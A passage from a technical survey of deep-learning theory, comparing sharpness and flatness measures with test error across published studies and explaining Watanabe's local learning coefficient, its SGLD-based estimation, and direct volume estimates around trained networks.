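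Merging rescaled copies into one point discards this information. In the example with two solutions, a thin low-loss strip around xy = 1 has about 12 times the initialization probability of a strip of the same width in p around xy = 3, even though the quotient curvatures are equal. Runs end at multiplication by 1 about 31 times as often as at multiplication by 3, so the initialization probability correctly predicts which solution is more common but understates the difference. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the initialization probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.3, and runs split 53 percent to 47 percent between multiplication by 1 and multiplication by 3. The first five rows of the table do not change, because none of those measures depends on the initialization distribution.

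## Checking flatness against generalization

Adaptive sharpness, relative flatness and the quotient curvature all pass the rescaling test, but they disagree about whether multiplication by 3 is sharper than multiplication by 1. Choosing among them requires an outside standard. The standard researchers have used longest is test error, the error on data a network did not see in training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed flat minima to explain why some networks generalize. Checking that explanation only requires measuring the flatness and test error of a set of trained networks, whereas checking whether gradient descent is more likely to reach flat minima requires many repeated runs and an estimate of volume.

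Flatter solutions may or may not generalize better, whether or not gradient descent is more likely to reach them. In the loss with solutions at xy = 1 and xy = 3, 97 percent of runs from standard Gaussian starts end at multiplication by 1, which adaptive sharpness ranks as the flatter solution. This solution has no test error if new data follow the rule "multiply by 1", but if they follow "multiply by 3", it fails and the sharper solution has no test error. The training loss is the same in both cases, so changing the test data can reverse the relation between flatness and test error without changing where any run ends.

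### Large and small batches

The modern debate began with an experiment on batch size, the number of training examples SGD uses to compute each step. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on image and speech data, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They used Adam throughout, repeated each run from five random starts and trained until the loss stopped falling. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly with both batch sizes, but the large-batch networks did worse on test data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

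Their sharpness measure is the largest rise of the loss inside a small box around the final weights, divided by one plus the loss at those weights. By this measure, the large-batch minima were 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch minima. When the search covered only a random 100-dimensional subspace, they were 12 to 84 times as sharp. The loss around a large-batch minimum rose steeply only in a small subspace, about 5 percent of the dimensions, and was fairly flat in most other directions. Volume depends on the curvature in every direction, so this result is weak evidence about it.

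Keskar and colleagues then tried to improve large-batch training, and the results are more informative about flatness than their original comparison. One attempt used data augmentation, which adds flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images. The table gives test accuracy followed by sharpness for the four image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

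| Network | Small batch | Large batch | Large batch, augmented | Small batch, augmented (accuracy only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.0%, 29 | 77.3%, 707 | 82.5%, 232 | 83.6% |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.2%, 9 | 87.3%, 925 | 90.3%, 469 | 89.8% |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.6%, 30 | 46.5%, 259 | 53.0%, 104 | 54.6% |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.1%, 13 | 57.8%, 422 | 65.9%, 271 | 63.1% |

With augmentation, large batches did about as well as small ones, and on the deep CIFAR-100 network they did better. The large-batch minima were still 3 to 54 times as sharp as the original small-batch minima. Penalizing each step for moving the weights far brought large-batch accuracy on MNIST up to 98.1 percent, level with small batches, at a minimum almost 190 times as sharp. Keskar and colleagues read these results as a failure to cure the sharpness. The results also show that most of the sharpness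 can remain after the gap in test accuracy has closed, which is hard to explain if sharpness caused the gap.

Part of the difference in sharpness between small-batch and large-batch minima may come from the length of the weight vectors. All six networks used batch normalization, so multiplying a unit's incoming weight vector by c leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature by c². Small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting weights as large-batch runs. If the small-batch weight vectors were also longer by that factor, length alone would make the small-batch minima 9 to 100 times as flat.

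The number of training steps is another possible cause. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, one pass through the data takes 195 steps with a batch of 256 but only 10 with a batch of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed training for longer. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the 2017 paper's experiments removed the generalization gap entirely by adjusting the number of weight updates. The survey also reports that ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images lost no accuracy when the learning rate was raised in proportion to the batch size and warmed up gradually.

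### Correlations over thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They tried three values of each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 trained networks. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss alone would predict test error.

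"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" compares more than 40 measures by Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that a measure ranks in the same order as the generalization gap (test error minus training error) minus the share that it ranks in the opposite order. The best sharpness measure is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, in proportion to each weight's size, before training error passes 10 percent. Its τ was 0.48, so it ranked about 74 percent of the pairs correctly. A version that ignores the size of the weights had a τ of 0.40. The norm of the weights had a τ of 0.07, and a bound built from the largest singular value of each layer had a τ of −0.54, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

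*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued against averaging over settings, because an average can hide a setting where a measure always fails. It instead evaluated how badly each measure does in its worst setting. It tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and found that, for each measure, some change of settings made it predict the wrong direction every time. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth.

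This standard is strict. One bad setting is enough to refute a claim that flatness explains generalization everywhere, but a measure can fail the standard and still be useful for comparing, say, learning rates on one architecture. Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point with a linear classifier, whose test error has a bound that depends on the length of its weight vector. The bound can match the error well on classifiers straight from training, but only because the training data and the learning method together determine the length. Doubling the vector afterwards changes the bound without changing any prediction, so the bound no longer matches the error. Rescaling a ReLU network likewise changes its raw sharpness without changing its predictions.

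### Adaptive sharpness on larger networks

The correlations above come from small image networks, and many of the measures change under rescaling. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, repeated the check with adaptive sharpness, which scales the change to each weight by that weight's size. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and measured sharpness on the same points for all of them. They tested the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and the weaker one that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

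They found support for neither. Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Another version normalizes the class scores so that confidence does not affect the result. It separated networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, but this grouping did not match test error.

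The negative correlations were most consistent out of distribution, on inputs of a different kind from those in training. One experiment used 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions did worse on three variants of ImageNet, one of which consists of sketches, and so did versions fine-tuned with higher learning rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that small learning rates, which went with sharper networks, change the pre-trained features less, and that these features work better on unfamiliar images because they come from a much larger data set.

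They also examined 50 copies of BERT, a language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the data. They performed almost equally on ordinary test data, but their error on one set of unusual sentence pairs ranged from 45 to 95 percent. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

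These networks were larger than the ones in earlier studies, and many had not fitted their training data perfectly. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 percent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, τ was 0.30 for one variant of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for the other. For the transformers, τ was −0.68 for one variant.

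A diagonal linear network shows why no single measure could work for all data. It multiplies input i by uᵢvᵢ, so each input has its own copy of the running example. With suitably standardized inputs and a scaling that cancels the imbalance between uᵢ and vᵢ, the average-case adaptive sharpness at a perfect fit is the sum of the |uᵢvᵢ|, and the worst-case version is the largest of them. If one solution has the products (2, 0, 0, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1, 1), the first is flatter by the average-case measure (2 against 4) and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure (1 against 2). The average-case measure suits problems where only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits problems where all of them matter about equally, so choosing between the measures requires knowing which kind of problem the data pose.

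### Results since 2025

Shoham and colleagues argue that flatness predicts generalization when measured by soft rank, which roughly counts the directions that the data determine. They prove that the expected gap between test and training loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training examples if the network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and some further conditions hold. For example, a soft rank of 1,000 with 20,000 examples would mean a gap of about 0.05.

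They tested this on networks with one to three layers, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images. They varied the training set size from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, along with the batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero). They used the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian.

| Measure | Kendall's τ with the generalization gap |
|---|---|
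| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| ½ log det(F/λ + I) | 0.82 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The measure in the second row is the negative logarithm of the product of square roots in MacKay's Occam factor, with the weight decay λ in the role of the prior. So a local volume ranks these networks by generalization gap almost as well as soft rank does, and far better than the two most common sharpness measures. But both successful measures include λ. Raising it lowers them even if the curvature stays the same, and also tends to reduce overfitting, which could account for some of the correlation. Shoham and colleagues also found that soft rank predicts the gap less well the more a network overfits. They tested no networks on the scale of the vision transformers for which adaptive sharpness failed, so their results do not contradict that failure.

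A different kind of evidence comes from grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Taleghani and colleagues describe an experiment that added a penalty steering networks away from flat solutions (those with low relative flatness values). These networks took much longer to generalize. Manipulating neural collapse, the clustering of a network's internal features by class that appears at about the same time, had no such effect. The experiment gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed flatness themselves. However, Jiang and colleagues had warned that adding a measure to the training loss can make optimization harder for reasons unrelated to the measure, which could explain the delay. The penalty also delayed generalization without preventing it.

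On the other side, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that measures computed from a trained network's weights are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can change them greatly while test error hardly moves. Their main example is a norm of the weights, but they also tested a form of average-case sharpness based on how much random noise the weights tolerate. It gave nearly the same value for ResNet-50 networks trained on MNIST, on images of clothing and on CIFAR-10, although these data sets differ widely in difficulty and the test errors differed accordingly.

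They also prove that, for a network whose output does not depend on the length of its weights, training with a fixed learning rate and training with an exponentially growing rate and a matching weight decay can produce the same function at every step. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude between the two runs. Training itself can therefore produce rescaled copies of a network.

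Instead of flatness, Zhang and Louis use the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. A bound based on this probability ranked the three data sets correctly and rose smoothly as they corrupted more of the labels. The bound does not depend on the optimizer or learning rate. It also does not account for how training changes a network's internal features, because they compute the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, also uses a measure other than flatness, and bounds the error by how uncertain the labels remain given the network's features.

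### Settings that change sharpness and test error together

A correlation between flatness and test error across training runs does not show that flatness affects test error. For example, changing the learning rate can flatten the minimum and separately improve the function the network learns. Jiang and colleagues describe this problem, and their results illustrate how serious it is. For each hyperparameter, they computed the rank correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap among networks that differed only in that hyperparameter. They also ranked the values of each hyperparameter by how well they are conventionally expected to generalize, with larger learning rates ranked better, for example, and calculated how well this ranking alone predicts the gap.

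| Setting that varies | τ of the best sharpness measure | τ of the setting's conventional order |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |

For the learning rate and weight decay, sharpness predicts the generalization gap about as well as the hyperparameter setting itself. For batch size, depth and dropout, it predicts the gap less well than the setting does. Sharpness adds some information for the optimizer and width, but its correlations with the gap there are low.

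Varying one setting at a time does not remove the confound, because that setting can still affect both sharpness and the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how much knowing the sharpness reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, once up to two of the settings are known. In the least favourable case, it removed about 5 percent of the remaining uncertainty, similar to observing the true gap with random noise of 5 percentage points added. They could not hold all seven settings fixed, because each combination has only one network, which leaves nothing to compare.

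The learning rate directly affects sharpness, because gradient descent with step size η can settle only at minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is below 2/η. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises. Flatness therefore appears to improve generalization when high learning rates do, as for ResNets trained from scratch, and to worsen it when high learning rates are harmful, as for fine-tuned CLIP.

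Varying the amount of training data can produce a correlation of either sign between sharpness and the generalization gap. More data usually narrows the gap, and most sharpness measures fall with it when each network is measured on its own training set. But the correlation had the opposite sign when Fan and colleagues measured every image network on the same small data set.

The BERT experiment avoids the confound because only the seed varied. The correlation between flatness and generalization was practically zero. Researchers can also change flatness on purpose, as in the grokking study and sharpness-aware training, but then they have to show that the intervention changed nothing else that affects generalization.

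### Using these results to predict landing

The batch-size experiment says the most about landing probability, although Keskar and colleagues did not design it for that. The volume of a low-loss region A depends on the loss and the initialization distribution, and neither changes with the batch size. In the ratio of the landing probabilities under small and large batches, the volume therefore cancels:

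P_small(A)/P_large(A) = D_small(A)/D_large(A)

If small-batch runs tend to end in flatter regions than large-batch runs, the difference is thus due to density. A volume calculation gives the same prediction for both batch sizes, so it cannot be exactly right for both, but it could still be roughly right if volumes differ between regions by far more than the batch size changes the density.

Test error doesn't measure how likely gradient descent is to reach a solution. A measure that predicts test error well, like soft rank, may still be a poor estimate of volume. The log-determinant in the experiments of Shoham and colleagues comes closer to estimating volume, but its prior comes from the weight decay, and the claim about which solutions gradient descent reaches needs the initialization distribution. The probability that Zhang and Louis use does come from random weights, but it is the total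 volume of all functions that fit the training set. It is useful for comparing data sets, but not for determining which of two solutions to the same problem training is more likely to reach.

A weak correlation between flatness and test error does not count against the claim that gradient descent is more likely to reach flatter minima. Studies of this correlation include only minima that training reached. If nearly all runs ended in very flat regions, the networks would differ little in flatness, and the correlation could disappear even though flatness determined where training ended.

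The fine-tuned copies of BERT come closest to testing whether gradient descent is more likely to reach functions that occupy a larger volume of parameter space, since they show how much the outcomes of one training procedure can vary. A full test would sort such runs by the function they reached, count the runs that reached each function, and compare the counts with the volumes. But the 50 runs may all have reached different functions, in which case every count would be one and the counts could not show which functions are more likely.

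## Measuring how volume shrinks at a degenerate minimum

Comparing a function's volume with how often training reaches it requires computing the volume, but the quadratic formula gives infinity at almost every minimum of a large network. The minima usually form valleys, where the loss stays the same along some directions, and valleys can cross. In the running example with target 1, the minima form the curve xy = 1. With target 0, the loss is ½x²y² and the minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. All second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the Hessian there contains no information about the shape of the loss.

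### Watanabe's volume law

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe studied such minima in singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Take a small ball around a minimum w*, and let V(ε) be the Lebesgue volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, then as ε goes to zero

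V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. This λ is not one of the eigenvalues λᵢ of earlier sections. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) calls it the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w* and proposes a way to estimate it in large networks. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases. When m = 1, halving a small ε adds about λ bits to the description of the low-loss region.

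Three losses on the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1 show the difference:

| Loss | Shape of region | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁶ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Disc | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | Strip | 0.04 | 0.004 | ½ | 1 |
| x²y² | Cross | 0.22 | 0.032 | ½ | 2 |

Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 shrinks the area of the disc by a factor of 100, the strip by 10 and the cross by only about 7. The strip has the same width everywhere, but the arms of the cross widen towards the centre, and integrating their width gives the logarithm in the formula.

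If the loss is quadratic in r directions and constant in the rest, λ is r/2. With no constant directions, λ is half the number of weights, and the law reduces to the quadratic formula. A direction in which the loss grows like x⁴ contributes ¼ to λ. For more complicated shapes, Watanabe changes to coordinates in which the loss is a product of even powers. Polar coordinates do this for x² + y², where the loss becomes ρ² and a small piece of area is ρ dρ dθ. If the loss grows like ρ^(2k) and the area factor like ρ^h, the exponent is (h + 1)/(2k). Here h and k are both 1, so the exponent is 1. When several coordinates each give a ratio, λ is the smallest and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For x²y², both x and y give ½, so m is 2.

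Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) say in *From Global to Local* that finding these coordinates is intractable for most networks. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, are an exception. Miki Aoyagi derived exact values of λ for these networks.

### Why λ survives a change of coordinates

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that always lies between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. If Ṽ(ε) is the volume in the new coordinates, then

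c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε)

A bounded factor changes c but not λ or m, because it cannot change a power of ε. The change of units in the example from Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied the volume by about 10^477, but the exponent is 500 before and after.

Rescaling is also a smooth invertible map from the neighborhood of one minimum to that of another, so it doesn't change λ. Near any minimum (b, 1/b) of the running example, we can use xy − 1 as one coordinate and the position along the valley as the other. The loss is half the square of the first coordinate, so λ = ½ at every b. But c does vary with b. Within a small ball of radius r, the low-loss area is about 4r√ε at (1, 1) and 0.57r√ε at (10, 0.1), so c differs by a factor of about seven.

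The invariance fails where a change of coordinates has no smooth inverse at the minimum. Suppose the loss is w², with its minimum at w = 0, and a program stores v and computes w = v². The loss becomes v⁴, and λ drops from ½ to ¼. The drop is reasonable because the two versions also train differently.

### When λ decides a comparison

For two minima A and B with the same multiplicity, the volume ratio is approximately

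V(A)/V(B) ≈ (c_A/c_B) · ε^(λ_A − λ_B)

If λ is lower at A by 10, the second factor is 10⁴⁰ at ε = 10⁻⁴. This factor eventually outweighs any ratio of constants as ε goes to zero, but it may not at the thresholds used in practice. In the earlier example, rescaling two layers by a factor of 2 increased the local volume by a factor of about 10²⁷¹, entirely through c. A difference of 10 in λ offsets that increase only when ε is below about 10⁻²⁷, far below the precision to which anyone trains a network.

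Minima with the same λ can still differ in volume and in how often gradient descent reaches them. The minimum with curvatures 100 and 0.01 and the minimum with curvatures 2 and 2 both have λ = 1, but the first has twice the area. In the loss with solutions at xy = 1 and xy = 3, λ is ½ at both, but nearly all runs from standard Gaussian starts end at xy = 1. Widening the starting distribution makes the split more even without changing λ, because the initialization distribution affects only c.

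This limits how well λ answers the reparameterization objection. λ is invariant because it leaves out c, which contains everything that depends on the coordinates. But c also contains the region's initialization probability, which is needed to predict where training ends.

### From volume to Bayesian preference

The usual argument that learning favours low λ comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner gives the weights in a region A a total posterior probability proportional to

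Z(A) = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over A

where n is the number of training examples, Lₙ is the average loss on them and φ is the prior density. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral. So Z(A) is roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times the volume at threshold 1/n, and this volume is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The free energy is the negative logarithm of Z(A):

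F(A) ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

A region with lower free energy gets more posterior probability. If two regions fit the data equally well, the posterior favors the one with the lower λ by a factor that grows as a power of n. If their fits differ, the posterior depends on both loss and λ. With 60,000 examples, a solution whose λ is higher by 10 gets more posterior probability only if its average loss is lower by more than about 0.0018, ignoring constants. The required difference shrinks as n grows, so with more data the posterior can jump from a simpler solution to a more complex one that fits better.

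Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply this to grokking. They study networks with K hidden units that square their inputs and learn to add numbers modulo p. Such a network has 3pK weights. At a typical solution, they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2, which is half the weight count after subtracting one scaling direction per unit. Under some further conditions, a solution that effectively uses fewer distinct units has a lower λ. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with high λ to a generalizing solution with low λ, and they treat which solution the posterior prefers separately from when SGD moves. Their estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalization. If that account is right, a run that stops early ends at the memorizing solution, even though the generalizing one has far more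 posterior probability.

### Estimating λ by sampling near the trained weights

The method of Lau and colleagues measures how much the loss rises, on average, when random noise pushes the weights away from w*.

1. Set β = 1/log n and choose a strength γ for a pull towards w*. Together they define a probability distribution over weights proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).
2. Sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starting at w*. Each step moves the weights by s/2 times the sum of two terms, −nβ times the gradient on a small batch and −γ(w − w*), and then adds Gaussian noise of variance s to every weight.
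3. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps and compute

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − Lₙ(w*))

This works because, by the volume law with m = 1, the amount of weight space with a loss about z above the minimum is proportional to z^(λ−1). The sampler visits those weights with a frequency that falls as exp(−nβz), and the average z under the product of the two is exactly λ/(nβ). Crossings add an error because they put a logarithm in the volume law, and its effect fades very slowly as nβ grows. For x²y² on the square, perfect sampling at nβ = 10,000 would give an estimate of 0.41 for λ instead of 0.5.

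The pull towards w* also affects the estimate. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h contributes ½h/(h + γ/(nβ)), so the estimate is half the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues, with γ/(nβ) in place of their prior. Directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ) each contribute about ½, and much flatter ones contribute little. A rescaling that moves the curvature of many directions across γ/(nβ) therefore changes the estimate, although λ itself is invariant.

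Lau and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1.9 million weights on the 60,000 images of MNIST and estimated λ at about 1,000, using γ = 100. With β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450 and the cut-off curvature is about 0.018. The sampled weights had a loss about 0.18 above that of the trained network, so the estimate describes the loss landscape at a distance where the small-ε limit may not yet apply.

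The sampler needs careful tuning. If its steps are too small or too few, it does not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, it becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or the computation fails. Lau and colleagues recommend running it until the loss stops rising, keeping γ between 1 and 10 when the sampler misbehaves, and checking a standard measure of numerical error at a fraction of the steps. If the pull toward w* is weak, the sampler can wander to places with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, this means the sampler is in effect training the model. If the sampler settles where the loss is almost the same as at w*, noise dominates the difference between the two losses.

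### Tests of the estimator

Lau and colleagues mainly tested the accuracy of their λ estimates on deep linear networks, for which the lowest λ among all the global minima is known from theory. They generated between 54 and 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. However, they estimated λ at randomly chosen minima, where it can be higher than the theoretical value.

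Nobody knows the true λ for other networks. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy. The batch size result agrees with what Keskar and colleagues found, but unlike with their measure, rescaling cannot change the theoretical value of λ. Both results have the same limitation as evidence about volume.

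They also rescaled a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimate each time, within sampling error. They used the known rescaling factor to set the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, because the sampler would otherwise have needed prohibitively small steps. The experiment shows that a well-adapted sampler can recover an invariant value, but a user who doesn't know how a network's layers are balanced has to find suitable step sizes some other way.

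Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark by generating minima of deep linear networks where the exact λ is known at each minimum, and compared five samplers on it. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones, where λ is lowest, which exaggerates the gap between the two kinds. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight were less sensitive to the choice of step size, but both overestimated λ at typical minima. In a small language model, SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate estimates with no warning sign.

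They found no existing theorem that guarantees convergence in this setting. The standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and the loss of a linear network with N layers, a polynomial of degree 2N, exceeds that limit when N is greater than 1. Noise in the measured loss and uncertainty about the lowest loss in the region also cause error. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tests these sources of error on u² and u²v². If nβ is 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the lowest loss shifts the estimate by 10.

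A 1 percent error in a λ of 1,000 is an error of 10, which changes the computed volume at ε = 10⁻⁴ by a factor of 10⁴⁰. Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the estimation method, said in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the absolute size of the estimates for language models is most likely wrong, and that he trusts changes in the estimate during training more.

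### Does λ add anything to ordinary volume?

Researchers on AI safety forums disagree about whether singular learning theory adds much to the older idea that simple functions occupy more of weight space. Critics point out that the older idea needs no algebraic geometry, because if a computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, one can count the weight settings that compute each function.

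Defenders reply that the theory also predicts where, among the minima that compute one function, the volume concentrates. All minima of x²y² compute the same function, multiplication by zero, so a count for each function cannot distinguish the origin from the rest of the axes, but the volume law can. Critics answer that the location hardly matters if the function is the same. A count that treats nearly identical functions as one would also pick out the region around the origin. They add that if behaviour at infinitely small scales were essential to generalization, storing weights with fewer bits should have damaged generalization.

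The critics are right about the crossing when the goal is to predict which function training reaches. The exponent λ is more useful when two functions have different kinds of degenerate minima. Losses that grow like w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature, but λ is ¼ for the first and ⅙ for the second. Even then, λ only summarizes how V(ε) changes with ε, so it adds nothing for someone who can measure V(ε) directly at the threshold of interest.

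A related objection, from Joar Skalse, is that explaining a preference for simple functions by a preference for low λ is circular. Lau and colleagues accept this and give an example in which the more complicated function has the lower λ. A model with one weight w between 0 and 1 outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is ½ when the data come from f₁ and 1/16 when they come from f₂. So λ measures how easily a particular architecture represents a function. They think real networks may behave better than this contrived model, but have not proved it.

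### SGD is not a Bayesian sampler

The free-energy argument concerns a learner that samples from the posterior. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD, though SGD and many other optimizers can be derived as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. That derivation does not show that SGD visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability. Lau and colleagues only suspect that λ plays the same role for SGD. Murfet told Filan that the relation between SGD and the posterior is unlikely to be settled soon, and that it is hardest to establish when the two solutions being compared are far apart in weight space, because it then depends on the whole course of training.

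For the loss x²y², the share of low-loss area near the origin can be much larger than the share of gradient descent runs that end there. Points with x and y both within 0.1 of zero make up 18 percent of the low-loss region's area at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 55 percent at ε = 10⁻⁸, and their share approaches 100 percent as ε goes to zero. But gradient descent with very small steps keeps x² − y² constant, as in the running example, so it reaches the origin only from starting points where |x| = |y|. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from the square, only 3.5 percent of runs end within 0.1 of the origin.

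*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, starting at zero loss, in the limit of small learning rates. For the loss x²y², the valley along the x-axis widens towards the origin. The noise keeps pushing the weights off the axis, and the gradient then pushes them back towards the axis and also towards the origin. The resulting pull towards the origin is proportional to 1/x, so it grows without limit as the weights approach. A heuristic calculation indicates that they reach the origin and stay there. For x⁴y², the weights move from the x-axis, where λ is ½, to the y-axis, where it is ¼, and remain on it. Larsson also derives a candidate for the limiting motion under general analytic losses, in which the weights move to ever lower λ, or to higher m when λ is equal.

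This gives the critics a possible mechanism by which noisy training could favour degenerate minima, but only under narrow conditions. Larsson does not prove that the noisy process converges to the candidate motion. The results require an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and do not immediately extend to noise whose strength depends on direction, as it does in SGD. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the common models of SGD's noise, in turn, assume quadratic minima, while the minima of neural networks are degenerate.

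## Estimating the volume around a trained network directly

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast a low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold falls, but not how large the region is at a given threshold. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, estimated the region's volume by moving away from a trained network in random directions until the loss became too high. Scherlis and Belrose showed that this method almost always greatly underestimates the volume, and found a way to reduce the error.

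### Measuring outwards from a trained network

The procedure needs only the trained weights, which Scherlis and Belrose call the anchor, and a way to compute the network's cost function at other weights.

1. Choose a cost, such as the training loss, and a threshold ε.
2. Draw a random direction u in weight space.
3. Find the radius r(u), the distance from the anchor at which the cost reaches ε. Scherlis and Belrose use a binary search, which halves the interval containing the crossing point at each step.
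4. Repeat for k directions and average the n-th powers of the radii, where n is the number of weights.

The volume is then

V = ωₙ × average of r(u)ⁿ

where ωₙ is the volume of the n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The formula treats the region as a bundle of narrow cones that meet at the anchor. A cone that reaches out to distance r has the same volume as the matching cone of a ball of radius r, and the volume of that ball is ωₙrⁿ.

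The method measures a star-shaped region, which contains a point only if the loss stays below the threshold along the straight line from the anchor to that point, so it leaves out parts of the low-loss region that lie around a bend. At ε = 0.005 in the running example, the low-loss strip along the positive branch of xy = 1 is infinitely long, but the star-shaped region around (1, 1) runs only from x = 0.44 to x = 2.04 and has an area of 0.243.

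Huang and colleagues used the training loss to define the region. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the anchor's predictions and those of the network at the new weights, so their region contains networks that behave like the anchor, whether or not the anchor's answers are right. This divergence is exactly zero at the anchor, even if training stopped far from a minimum. Scherlis and Belrose also expect these regions to be more compact and closer to star-shaped than regions of low loss.

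Using a loss threshold of 0.1 and 3,000 directions, Huang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks they had deliberately made bad by "poisoning", which adds a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra examples. A ResNet-18 poisoned during training on house-number images classified every training image correctly but only 28.2 percent of the test images, while a normally trained one got 97.1 percent of the test images right. On this data set, the regions around good minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad minima.

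A volume ratio of 10^10,000 corresponds to a small difference in width. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 269,722 weights, so increasing a region's radius by 9 percent in every direction multiplies its volume by about that much.

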